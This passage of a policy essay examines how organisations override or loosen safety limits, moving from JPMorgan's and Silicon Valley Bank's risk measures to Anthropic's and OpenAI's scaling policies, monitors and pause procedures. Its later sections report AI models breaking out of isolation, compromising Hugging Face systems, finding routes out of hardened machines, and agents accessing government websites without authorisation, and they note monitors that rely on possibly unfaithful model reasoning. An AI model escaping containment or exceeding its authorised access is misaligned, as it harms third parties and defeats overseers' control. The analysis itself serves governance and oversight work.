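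The board has the opposite problem, and it also wants the work to continue. Public disclosure can partly make up for this, even when few people understand the details, because directors and regulators then know that a journalist or a court may later ask what they did about it. But the public may also overreact. On 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales, and customers tried to withdraw $42 billion the next day. An executive who expects that kind of response has a strong reason to avoid an honest announcement.

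### Now or later

Disclosure under comply or explain is slow. If a company appoints its chief executive as chair in January, it may not have to explain the decision until its annual report comes out more than a year later. By contrast, the American nuclear regulator sends its letter about an exception within two working days of the written request, and a Canadian directive must be published immediately.

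Delay weakens deterrence because, by the time an override is disclosed, the leaders may have left or people may have lost interest. If delay halves the expected penalty for a bad override in the invented model from 0.4 to 0.2, harmful overrides follow 10% of breaches. Delay also prevents outsiders from stopping an override while it still matters. A two-week permission will have ended long before an annual report or an AI developer's periodic risk report describes it.

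Publishing immediately has a serious drawback when the limit concerns security. If the developer announces that 3.5% of its agents' actions are going unmonitored, an attacker learns that it is a good time to act. Disclosing later also lets the company report whether the missing records turned up. But readers who know the outcome tend to judge by it and forgive a reckless decision that turned out well.

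A company can avoid most of these problems by filing the form immediately and publishing it later. Within a day, the full form goes to the board and to the regulator, if there is one. The software stamps the time and prevents later edits. When the signers approve the override, they set a date for the public version to appear, say 30 days after the override expires. They shouldn't be able to postpone that date themselves, for the same reasons they shouldn't be able to renew the override themselves.

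### What redaction leaves

Some details should stay secret. Companies have worried that reporting on cyber security under the Code's new provision on internal controls will help attackers. The FRC's *Provision 29 Mythbuster* says that companies should leave out commercially sensitive information and the details of technical controls. The board still has to explain how it checked that the controls worked and what it concluded.

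The same division would suit an override. The developer can withhold which channel the monitor missed and which server failed. It can safely publish the limit, the reading, how long the permission lasted, who signed, what kind of reason they gave, and whether a later check confirmed it. A reader who learns that the head of engineering expected at least 3,000 late records and found 3,460 can judge the decision without knowing where the server is. The reader can't judge it if the public version says only that the company continued "for operational reasons".

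Redaction can remove most of disclosure's deterrent effect, even if the company publishes a notice of every override. In the invented model, readers condemned 80% of bad overrides and 10% of good ones. If redaction leaves them condemning 10% of both, the penalty to leaders for a bad override falls to 0.05, and harmful overrides follow 17.5% of breaches, nearly as many as with no disclosure.

Readers can't reliably assume that a redacted override was bad, because companies sometimes have good reasons for secrecy. Suppose a developer makes 100 overrides, of which 20 are bad, and redacts the reasons for all 20. If it publishes the other 80 in full, readers can infer that the redacted ones are bad. But if 40 of the good overrides involve real security details, the company redacts those too, and only 20 of the 60 redacted overrides are bad. The legitimate redactions then make the bad overrides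 harder to identify, and an executive can truthfully say that most redacted overrides were justified.

The people who sign an override shouldn't decide alone what to black out. In Britain, the chairs of two parliamentary committees still receive ministerial directions that are kept confidential, which is a reasonable model. An AI developer could give the complete file to an outside reviewer with the right security clearance, who would publish a short statement on whether the redactions hid anything that would change a reader's opinion of the decision. The reviewer would need to see every override, including those published in full, because a reviewer who saw only some of them couldn't tell how the company had chosen them.

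## Changing the limit or the measurement instead of overriding

A reviewer who reads every override still sees only what the company counted as a breach. If overriding is too burdensome, leaders can raise the limit, change how staff measure the indicator, redefine what it covers, or rewrite the policy so that a breach no longer triggers anything. With nothing to override, nobody has to give reasons, find a second signer, set an end date or tell the board.

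In the running example, 7,000 of the agents' 200,000 daily actions went unmonitored, which is 3.5% against a limit of 2%. The head of engineering might propose leaving out actions that only read files, since reading does less damage than editing. Suppose read-only actions make up half of all actions and 5,500 of the unmonitored ones. The unmonitored share then falls to 1,500 out of 100,000, or 1.5%, and the agents get their access back. The proposal has some merit, but the monitor still misses 7,000 actions a day, and an agent that reads a file of passwords can do a lot of harm.

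### Why a strict override procedure invites this

In the invented model, an override penalty of 0.4 stops leaders with a bias of 0.4 from making any harmful overrides. If they can change the measurement instead, at a penalty of only 0.1, they do so whenever *s* is above −0.3. They then set the default aside in 65% of breaches and do harm in 15%, while the recorded override rate is zero. Raising the override penalty to 0.7 would make no difference, because leaders are already avoiding overrides.

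A change to the rule is also worth more to leaders than an override because it lasts. Suppose they expect five more breaches. With the limit in place, each breach is worth an average of 0.25 to them, after subtracting the burden of any override. Without the limit, they would carry on whenever it suited them, and each such occasion would be worth 0.49. The difference over five occasions is 1.2, so they would accept up to three times the burden of one override to remove the limit. Changing a rule therefore has to be considerably harder than overriding it, but it is much easier at a company where an engineer can edit the monitoring script in an afternoon.

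### JPMorgan's new model

JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office invested the bank's spare deposits. By 2012 it also held a large portfolio of credit derivatives, which are bets on whether companies will pay their debts. The bank limited value-at-risk, an estimate of the loss it should stay within on 95 trading days out of 100, to $95 million for the office and $125 million for the whole bank. In mid-January 2012 the derivatives pushed both figures over their limits, according to *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

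The chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and the chief risk officer, John Hogan, approved a temporary increase in the bank's limit to $140 million, until 31 January. This was a reasonably well-documented override, with a written request, two signatures and an end date about a week away. Just before it expired, the office switched to a new value-at-risk model that halved its reading, from $132 million to $66 million. That ended the breach even though the office had not reduced its positions, so the bank never had to decide whether to renew the increase. The face value of the positions tripled, from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion at the end of March 2012.

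The office had been working on the new model since 2011, not just for this occasion, because it believed the old one overstated the risk. The bank's model reviewers approved the new model, but the office's own staff had designed it, and it ran on spreadsheets that someone had to update by copying and pasting. The bank's internal inquiry later found that one formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which halved the result and made the market look calmer than it was.

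Between January and April, the office breached its risk limits and warning levels more than 330 times. The subcommittee found that managers mostly ignored the breaches or ended them by raising the limit. Another measure, which nobody had changed, showed a possible loss of $6.3 billion over a year, but one of the office's risk officers dismissed the figure as garbage. The portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion. In May the bank returned to the old model and corrected the office's average value-at-risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

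### Silicon Valley Bank's loyal depositors

Silicon Valley Bank changed an assumption instead of a whole model. Like most banks, it owned long-term bonds and owed money to depositors who could withdraw it at any time. When interest rates rise, long-term bonds lose value, but deposits that stay at a low rate partly offset the loss because the bank can keep borrowing cheaply. The bank's estimate of this offset depends on how long it expects depositors to stay.

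A hypothetical bank has $100 billion in assets and $90 billion in deposits, which leaves $10 billion of its own. A rise in interest rates cuts the value of an asset or a debt by roughly the rise times its duration, a measure of how many years the money is tied up. If the assets have a duration of four years, a two-percentage-point rise costs the bank $8 billion. If the deposits have a duration of one year, the bank gains back $1.8 billion, so it loses $6.2 billion, or 62% of its own money. If the staff instead assume that the deposits have a duration of three years, the bank gains back $5.4 billion and the loss is only 26%. With a limit of 30%, the new assumption removes the breach without the bank selling any bonds.

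Silicon Valley Bank had breached its long-term limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017, according to the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of its supervision of the bank. In April 2022, the bank changed how it measured this risk by lengthening the assumed duration of its deposits, citing a consultant's study and its own analysis. The Federal Reserve judged the change poorly supported because the bank had little history to go on, its deposits had grown very recently, its clients were unusual, and rising rates tend to make depositors leave sooner. The new assumption made the risk look smaller without reducing it. Over the same period, the bank gave up hedges that would have protected it against higher rates.

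The run on the bank came the following March. No sensible model of deposits would have predicted a run that extreme, but the bank had raised its estimate of how long depositors would keep their money there just as they had more reason to move it.

### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

AI developers mostly write their limits in words rather than numbers, so they can change a limit by editing a document. Anthropic's safety policy is the best-documented case because the company has revised it eight times since it first appeared in September 2023.

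The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to pause training more capable models, or delay their release, if its safety measures fell behind. The last version before the 2026 rewrite still set a default, under which the company could deploy or even store a model only if its abilities were far enough below certain thresholds or the required safeguards were in place.

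There was also an escape clause, which at first covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival close to causing a catastrophe, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI. The second version broadened the clause so that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to regulate.

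Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from a high level of safeguards and could lower it if rivals didn't match it. Under the new policy, it starts from a lower level and raises it if rivals do the same or if Anthropic has a clear lead. The company can therefore carry on without the escape clause it previously needed. The new version did not lower any safeguard already in place, and it added regular public risk reports and a published list of safety goals.

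The main reason Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives is a collective-action problem, in which no company can fix the danger alone. If one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company wrote that this hadn't happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. It also argued that nobody can yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold or which safeguards it will then need. The policy now asks for a strong argument that a model is safe, whereas earlier versions listed required controls.

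Another reason is that the severe default put pressure on the measurement itself. Williams and Freund explain that the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could mean very costly safeguards or a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, has made this argument at length. It is probably the company's best one, because a risk assessment isn't worth much if people are afraid to err in one direction. It also supports milder consequences at lower thresholds, which the company could have tried before removing the pause in version 3.0.

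### The critics' case

Even critics accept parts of this change. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz thanks Anthropic for announcing the change in advance and thinks that quietly changing the policy just before a release would have been much worse. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, calls the old policy unworkable and agrees that Anthropic was right to abandon it.

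They object that people relied on the commitment. Habryka recalls Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, had told a sceptic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear". He has since explained that he was describing the conditions, not promising that they would never change. Mowshowitz finds this unconvincing and thinks Anthropic benefited from the impression that the commitment was firm. People chose jobs and allies partly because of that impression. Outsiders have less reason to believe the company's next commitment if it could withdraw this one.

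Mowshowitz also points out that the new position is far from the old escape clause, which allowed Anthropic to relax if someone else crossed a threshold first and the extra risk from Anthropic was therefore small. The company is now willing to cross first. Comparisons with less careful rivals could then excuse almost anything, and other developers may feel freer to drop their own commitments.

Sam Bowman of Anthropic replied that the company had misjudged how favourable the political environment would be by now, and that the new commitments still matter because outsiders can verify more of them. Williams and Freund were rather negative at first but became more positive. They had never thought a pause likely, and they prefer an honest policy to one the company wouldn't follow. They also worry that other developers will copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency.

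The collective-action problem is a serious reason to have an escape clause, but the old policy already had one. The company had to invoke it for a particular model on a particular day and admit that the danger was real. Version 3.0 removed that requirement by making a rival's recklessness part of the rule rather than grounds for an exception. The company must still acknowledge when its models pose significant risks, and its board must approve any decision that relies heavily on comparisons with rivals.

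### Redefining automated research

Anthropic has repeatedly reworded one of its thresholds, which concerns AI systems that do AI research. Such systems could make AI progress too fast for anyone to manage.

| Version | What crosses the threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.1 and 2.2 (2025), lower level | A model that could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely |
| 2.1 and 2.2 (2025), higher level | A model that could dramatically accelerate the scaling of AI |
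| 3.0 (February 2026) | A model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Models that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly owing largely to automation and likely to speed up further |

Version 3.0 merged the two levels into one, set at about where the upper level had been. The lower level had required Anthropic to produce an "affirmative case", a document that identifies the main risks from a model pursuing the wrong goals and explains how the company has dealt with them. Anthropic restated this requirement in its public update log on 10 February 2026. Version 3.0 dropped it only two weeks later, which is uncomfortable timing, though Williams and Freund note that the new risk reports may contain some of the same analysis.

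Version 3.1, in April, reworded the threshold again. Anthropic described that revision as mostly a clarification but acknowledged some substantive changes to match what it had meant. The July revision, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), addresses a harder case, in which AI tools make research much faster than it would otherwise be, but overall progress stays level because something else is slowing down.

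The policy's own example of normal progress is a ninefold gain in a year, from three times the computing power and three times the efficiency. Doubling that rate would mean two years' progress in one, or an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If chips became scarce, the gain might be only threefold without AI tools and ninefold with them. The tools would then have doubled the rate of progress, since 3 × 3 = 9, but the total would be no higher than before. Under version 3.4, this doesn't cross the threshold.

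Anthropic reasons that the threshold should catch the start of runaway acceleration, and that a slowdown elsewhere may keep cancelling out the AI's contribution. That makes sense for a threshold about speed, but less so if the worry is that AI systems are doing research that people can't follow, because in this example they account for half of the progress.

It is hard to say whether the July wording is looser overall. It compares progress with the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much, which probably sets a higher baseline than the 2018–2024 average. But it also counts a doubling that the company only expects, and it adds replacing research staff as a separate way to cross the threshold. The May change to the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons was also mixed. The earlier text covered models that could significantly help a capable team make something far worse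 than COVID-19. The later text includes weapons about as bad as COVID-19, but requires that the model be able to stand in for one of the world's few leading specialists.

Anthropic at least keeps a change log. In a December 2025 comparison, Stelling and colleagues found that some developers' commitments had weakened without clear justification. They observe that outsiders can't easily tell adaptation from weakening unless a company lists and explains its changes. Anthropic's framework scored highest of the twelve, at 34%, and the median was 18%, but these scores predate version 3.0. They also found that several developers judge their risk relative to competitors. If each developer lowers its standards to match the others, standards can fall across the group without any developer breaching its own policy.

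### Telling a correction from an evasion

Limits are often wrong, and a breach is a natural time to find out because it prompts people to examine the measurement. Readings that pass a limit are also more likely than others to be too high by mistake, since an upward error can push a reading past the limit. Even honest corrections made after a breach will therefore tend to lower the reading, so a company with a record of lowering readings after breaches hasn't necessarily done anything wrong.

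The timing of a revision is still evidence of whether it is honest. Suppose staff honestly revise a measurement downward in 2.5% of months without a breach, and in 5% of months with one, because they look harder then. Suppose too that leaders who want to carry on push through a downward revision in 10% of the months in which they are in breach. Then only a third of the downward revisions made during a breach are honest, compared with all of those made in other months. These figures are invented, but with any figures that give leaders a motive, a downward revision is less likely to be honest if it is made during a breach.

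The reason people give for a change is a better guide than its date to whether the change is a correction. A correction rests on new information about the danger or the instrument, such as the discovery that a server delayed the logs. If the reason would have been just as true when the company set the limit, or if it concerns only what the company would lose by stopping, the company is changing how much risk it will accept. It may be right to do so, but it should say that it is doing so.

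| Change | Was a limit already breached? | What was the reason? | What else changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan's model | Yes | The old model overstated the risk | The positions tripled |
| Silicon Valley Bank's assumption | Yes, on and off for five years | Depositors would stay longer | The bank gave up hedges |
| Anthropic's version 3.0 | None that the company declared | Pausing alone would not make the world safer, and the old rules were too rigid | The company added risk reports and safety goals |

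Both banks at least made testable claims. Anthropic's main argument is about what rivals would do during a pause, which no test of a model can confirm or refute. It isn't a claim that the models are less dangerous than Anthropic used to think, so the rewrite changed how much risk the company accepts, and did so fairly openly. The rewording of the research threshold is more like a correction, since the company explained which case had exposed the ambiguity, although it alone judges whether the new wording captures what it always meant.

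Another check is whether the same people would have accepted equally strong evidence for a change in the other direction. JPMorgan would surely not have started using a measure that doubled the office's reading within two weeks of someone asking for it.

### Rules for changing rules

The simplest protection is to treat any loosening of the limit or the measurement during a breach, or within (say) 90 days after one, as an override. It then has to meet all the conditions for an override, and it counts towards the override rate. Under this rule, someone outside JPMorgan's investment office would have had to approve the model that halved the reading, and the approval would have lapsed unless the model was shown to work.

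This requires a definition of loosening that doesn't depend on what the change is called. For a numerical limit, staff can rerun the past year's data under the new rule. If any day that used to be a breach no longer is one, the change is a loosening. Leaving out read-only actions is a loosening by this test. For a written policy, staff can check whether the new text permits anything the old text forbade. Changes that tighten some things and loosen others, like Anthropic's revised weapons threshold, should count as loosening. Otherwise, a company could hide a large concession behind a small improvement.

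Small increases also matter because they compound. Five successive increases of 15%, each easy to defend, raise a limit from 2% to about 4%. Comparing each proposed limit with the one from two years ago, as well as with last month's, makes the drift visible.

A rule that applies only after a breach also gives leaders a reason to change the limit or the measurement just before one. Anthropic rewrote its policy before declaring that anything had forced it to. That was more honest than waiting, but the rule would not have covered the change. The protection should therefore start earlier, for instance when a reading passes 80% of its limit or when the company forecasts that it will cross a threshold within a year.

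Running the old and new measurements side by side helps when nobody can tell at first who is right. Until the trial ends, the more cautious reading determines whether there is a breach. JPMorgan could have learned a lot this way in a few months. Losses should exceed a correct value-at-risk figure of this kind on about one day in 20, or three days in 60. If the model shows only half the true risk, and daily results follow a bell curve, losses will exceed the figure on about 12 days in 60. A bank that rejected any new model whose figure was exceeded on seven or more of the 60 days would wrongly reject a correct model about 3% of the time, and wrongly accept the faulty one about as often.

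An AI developer could do the same when it rewords a threshold, reporting for a year whether each new model crosses it under both the old and new wording. This is much harder with a phrase like "dramatic acceleration" than with a number, since the same people would be interpreting both versions. Stelling and colleagues make the related point that stating in advance how much risk is acceptable gives outsiders a fixed level to compare against when standards slip.

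Delaying any change that loosens a limit or measurement removes most of the motive for making it. If the change takes effect only 90 days after the company publishes it, it can't help a release planned for this week. With that delay, the new model proposed at JPMorgan in mid-January would have come into use in mid-April, when the losses were already plain. Stricter changes can take effect immediately. Anthropic's current policy requires board approval for any change, but it lets the company publish a new version on the day it takes effect, and it treats looser and stricter changes alike.

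A delay would have helped less at Silicon Valley Bank, which had tolerated its breaches for years and failed 11 months after changing its assumption. A reviewer who could reject the deposit study would have protected the bank better.

These requirements burden people who are right. If the log really is faulty, a 90-day wait would keep the agents suspended for no reason. The override avoids this by letting the head of engineering use the recovered records to get temporary permission within hours, while the proposed change to the measurement goes through its trial. The wait therefore mainly hinders people who wanted a permanent change because a temporary one would expire, and has little effect on honest engineers.

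A more serious objection is that companies will respond by promising less. If a limit is hard to loosen, a cautious lawyer will advise against setting a strict one, or will word it so vaguely that nobody can show a breach. In defending version 3.0, Karnofsky argues that companies don't yet know enough to choose binding commitments well. Some of that caution is healthy. A developer could also set its first limits for a stated period, perhaps a year, and publish with them a review date and the evidence that would lead it to relax them. It could then learn from experience without timing the revision to suit a release.

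## Override rules at frontier AI developers and in AI law

Anthropic and OpenAI both let the chief executive decide whether to carry on past a danger threshold. Anthropic's chief executive needs a long written argument and one colleague's approval to do so. OpenAI's rules still include a default stop, but its leaders can lift it without anyone else's agreement. An alarm procedure that OpenAI announced in August 2026 is the closest either company comes to presumptive escalation, but it applies to individual training runs and tests rather than to decisions about whole models.

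### Anthropic's risk reports

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, and its main obligation since then has been to report. Under version 3.4 of its policy, in force since July, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report describes what the models can do, what safeguards they have and how much risk remains, and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. If Anthropic finds that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any model it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

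Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report and decide what the company will develop or deploy. They then send their decisions, the report and any internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of the company's directors. The board therefore normally learns of a decision afterwards.

Anthropic may argue that its models add relatively little danger because other developers' models make the danger high anyway. If this argument plays a "major role", more people have to approve the report, and the board and the Trust must both do so explicitly. The report must also compare rivals' models and safeguards with Anthropic's, explain how the comparison affected the decision, and list what the company did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

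It makes sense to require more signatures for the argument that a company in a race will find most tempting. But the policy makes nobody outside the executive team responsible for deciding how large a role that argument played. If the chief executive and the officer call it a supporting point, their two signatures are enough.

The officer's independence is also doubtful. The same person proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, approves models and receives reports that the company has broken it. Staff can take a complaint to another executive instead, and a complaint about the officer must reach at least one director. But the policy does not stop the chief executive from replacing an officer who refuses to sign.

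Anthropic can depart from the safeguards in its latest risk report without anyone's approval. It promises either to keep to them or to report "noteworthy changes and deviations", generally in the next risk report. Under this comply-or-explain rule, the public might not hear of a departure for about seven months, because a report may leave out the 30 days before its publication and the next may be six months away. Anthropic also promises a "strong attempt" to keep lasting changes from significantly raising the risk, but it doesn't extend this to temporary changes or define how long "temporary" is. A company under this policy could leave 3.5% of its agents' actions unmonitored for two weeks and comply by reporting it afterwards.

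In an early example of such reporting, Anthropic listed in October 2024 a few ways in which it had fallen short of the first version of its policy. For instance, it had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The company judged that every lapse posed minimal risk, though readers had only its word for that. It also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six.

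Anthropic's rules for disclosure inside the company are stronger. It must give each report, without redactions, to at least 200 employees, which lets many people check whether the public version is misleading. The public version must show that each redaction exists and usually give a brief reason for it. Anthropic also promises to protect staff who report violations and to commission a yearly outside check on whether it followed its procedures.

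Anthropic must get an outside review of the report's substance only if a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and the redactions are too heavy for a reader to judge the conclusions. The Trust can also ask for a review, and it must approve the reviewers. Reviewers see almost everything, including what the public version leaves out, and publish their disagreements. But they may receive the report a week after the board does and then have 30 days to comment, so their findings can arrive more than a month after a model is in use. Anthropic hopes to move the review earlier, but it attaches no consequence to a reviewer's disagreement.

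Anthropic still promises to delay development or deployment in two situations, both involving models that cross the automated-research threshold. In the first, Anthropic has a clear lead and no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has it safely contained, and Anthropic must match their safeguards. Otherwise, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" a pause. Neither situation covers a close race with a careless rival, which is when leaders will most want to carry on. Strong evidence about every competitor is also hard to get. If there are five competitors, and Anthropic has an independent 80% chance of getting strong evidence about each, it will have evidence about all five only about a third of the time.

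### OpenAI's halt

OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. The 2025 version has two levels of danger, High and Critical. OpenAI may not deploy a model at the High level until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. At the Critical level, it must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. Those safeguards must protect people during development as well as after release.

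This is a real default stop, but OpenAI sets the standard for lifting it. By comparison, a bank regulator can't lift the default for a failing bank by publishing its own definition of a healthy bank.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research also comes earlier than OpenAI's and has a milder consequence. OpenAI's Critical level is a superhuman AI researcher, or several months in which models improve by a generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Anthropic's threshold includes a doubling of the rate of progress, and crossing it doesn't require a halt.

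OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the decisions, including "accepting any residual risks". OpenAI's leaders appoint the group's chair and appoint its members for one-year terms. They can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster". When a bank is failing, by contrast, the FDIC can block an alternative to closure by not replying.

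A committee of OpenAI's board can review the leaders' decisions, and the board can reverse them. Suppose the committee examines half of the leaders' bad decisions before a model is in use, and the board reverses 60% of those. This process stops 30% of the bad decisions. If the leaders instead needed the committee's agreement, and silence counted as refusal, only the 20% of bad decisions that the committee had examined and approved would go ahead. The requirement would stop the other 80%, but it would also delay the half of good decisions that the committee hadn't yet examined.

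OpenAI keeps a record of the advisory group's reasoning and publishes its own reasons for major deployments. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's assessment of a model's capabilities. But the framework doesn't specifically require leaders who reject a recommendation to write down why, or to tell the public that they rejected it.

The framework also has an escape clause for competition, and it is stricter than anything in Anthropic's current policy. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own only if it

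- has rigorously confirmed what the rival did,
- judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk,
- acknowledges the change in public, and
- keeps its safeguards stronger than the rival's and shares information to validate this.

Outsiders can check much of this because model releases are public. But the clause has no end date, so if the rival later improved its safeguards, OpenAI's wouldn't automatically return to their old level.

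In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) added the Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how the company meets legal requirements. When OpenAI accepts a model's risk under this framework, it records a justification and the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold. This is much like asking the writer of an override form what would change their mind. If the basis for accepting the risk is materially undermined, OpenAI promises a new assessment rather than a suspension.

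OpenAI's late-September proposal, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, would go further. It argues that a developer should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, so training would stop by default unless someone had made the case for it. A full safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument about risk, like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and was still writing the rules when it published the guidelines.

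Its November statement, as 日本時事新聞 reported, divides safeguards among research, internal use and public release. They include training without internet access and a review before deployment. Such a review puts the burden on the people who want to proceed, but the reviewers need the power to refuse.

### Thirty minutes to clear an alarm

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes an alarm procedure. Automated monitors watch training runs and tests in which models use tools, and page the safety, security and research teams about any likely violation of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

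The design has several strengths. The clock starts without leaders having to agree that something is wrong, and the people who want to continue have to produce the evidence. The only reason they can give is that the alarm is false, so a release scheduled for Friday wouldn't count.

But people have to carry out the pause, so the run presumably continues if nobody answers the page. OpenAI's announcement doesn't explain what happens if the research team thinks the alarm is false and the safety team disagrees, and it doesn't mention a written record. Without one, nobody can later check how often the teams dismissed real alarms.

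Software can also do a lot in half an hour. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors flagging something, so up to an hour may pass before a pause. The agents in the running example take 200,000 actions a day, or about 8,300 an hour. The on-command stop that OpenAI described in November takes 35 seconds, enough time for about 80 actions. Earlier that month, OpenAI had introduced Control Room, a way to track and stop AI workloads, according to its *Safety* news page.

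The monitors can also miss things. They rely partly on the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found this reasoning isn't always an accurate guide to a model's goals. OpenAI said it had designed its training to reduce the chance that models learn to hide their intentions in that reasoning.

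### Google DeepMind, and the rules side by side

Google DeepMind's rule is closer to a required review. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, a comparison on the forum LessWrong, quotes the framework as it stood in 2025. When a model reaches an alert threshold, one or more internal Google councils review and approve a response plan. The company also aimed to inform governments if a model posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

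| Rule | What follows by default | Who can decide to carry on | Written reasons | Second signature | End date | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | A public risk report, with a delay only in two situations that depend on rivals | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, plus the board and Trust if rivals play a major role | Yes | Yes, from a member of staff | None, but a new report every three to six months | Yes, with redactions |
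| OpenAI's Critical threshold | Development halts until OpenAI specifies safeguards | Chief executive or a delegate, whom the board can reverse | For major deployments | None | None | For major deployments |
| OpenAI's clause on rivals | Safeguards stay as they are | Chief executive or a delegate | Yes | None | None | Yes |
| OpenAI's highest-priority alarm | Teams pause the activity after 30 minutes | The teams, if they determine that the alarm is false | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not needed, since a false alarm is over | Not mentioned |
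| Google DeepMind's framework, 2025 | Internal councils approve a response plan | The councils | The plan itself | Depends on how many councils take part | None | To governments, in serious cases |

Anthropic's rules are strongest on written reasons and disclosure, and OpenAI's are strongest on the default itself. None of the rules for whole models sets a date when permission to continue expires.

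### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

OpenAI's Critical rule had its first test in the summer of 2026. During internal hacking tests with reduced safeguards, the company's models broke out of isolation and compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. OpenAI then stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. On 7 August it found that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have Critical hacking abilities.

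On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. The evidence suggests that this was a fresh decision rather than an application of the framework, although the framework requires roughly this kind of halt for a Critical model.

OpenAI wrote that it "wanted to take the time necessary" to meet its standards, and didn't say its framework had required the pause. The dates also fit a fresh decision, since the two weeks seem to have been over by 18 August, so the pause probably began by 4 August, before the finding about Astra. OpenAI tied two requirements to that finding: the strictest level of security for work involving Astra, and extra monitoring whenever the model used tools. Neither required all of Astra's development to stop. Some of its training and testing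 was continuing on systems that met the new security requirements, while many other jobs remained paused.

In its governance framework, OpenAI describes treating models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out. Under that approach, the halt would have applied to Astra from 7 August. OpenAI can reply, on a fair reading of the Preparedness Framework, that the halt didn't yet apply because Astra only "may" have been Critical at that point.

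OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that the model was Critical, the first to reach that level, and set out the safeguards this required. OpenAI therefore published the default stop together with the conditions for lifting it, so outsiders could not see whether the stop would hold. OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model became Critical, but was still rewriting it two weeks before the paper came out.

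In late September, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). Training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The Preparedness Framework has no rule requiring such a pause after unauthorised actions, and the 30-minute procedure covers only the activity that sets off an alarm, so this decision was also ad hoc. Because the condition for resuming was OpenAI's own confidence, outsiders had no way to tell when the pause should end.

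OpenAI later published more about why it was willing to resume. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, describes an offline training environment that the company's strongest models had attacked to find weaknesses. The models had found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet. This is useful evidence about the safeguards, but it didn't commit OpenAI in advance to any standard for restarting.

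OpenAI also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that September. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The company announced the delay the day before its annual conference for software developers, a bad time to have no new model to release. Together with the pauses, the delay is good evidence that OpenAI's leaders will sometimes stop despite strong commercial reasons to carry on, but much weaker evidence that the rules make them stop. Each pause followed an incident that was likely to become public, and nobody outside the company knows how often leaders considered a pause and decided against it.

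### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

In a comparable test of its own policy, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what current models had done. Version 3.4 of the policy accepts either basis.

Once the threshold is met, Anthropic must get outside review of any heavily redacted risk report, and its two promises to delay apply if it has the necessary evidence about its rivals. Meeting the threshold doesn't itself oblige the company to pause. The policy also recommends that any developer that meets the threshold make a strong argument that even malicious insiders couldn't use its models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models themselves are unlikely to cause one. Anthropic plans to work towards this but can't commit to meeting the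 recommendations unilaterally.

Even those limited consequences are open to interpretation. Outside review and the promises to delay apply only to models that Anthropic has concluded are "highly capable", meaning they cross the threshold. If the company expects only future models to cross it, it could argue that the rules don't apply to any current model. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation" and also approves the models.

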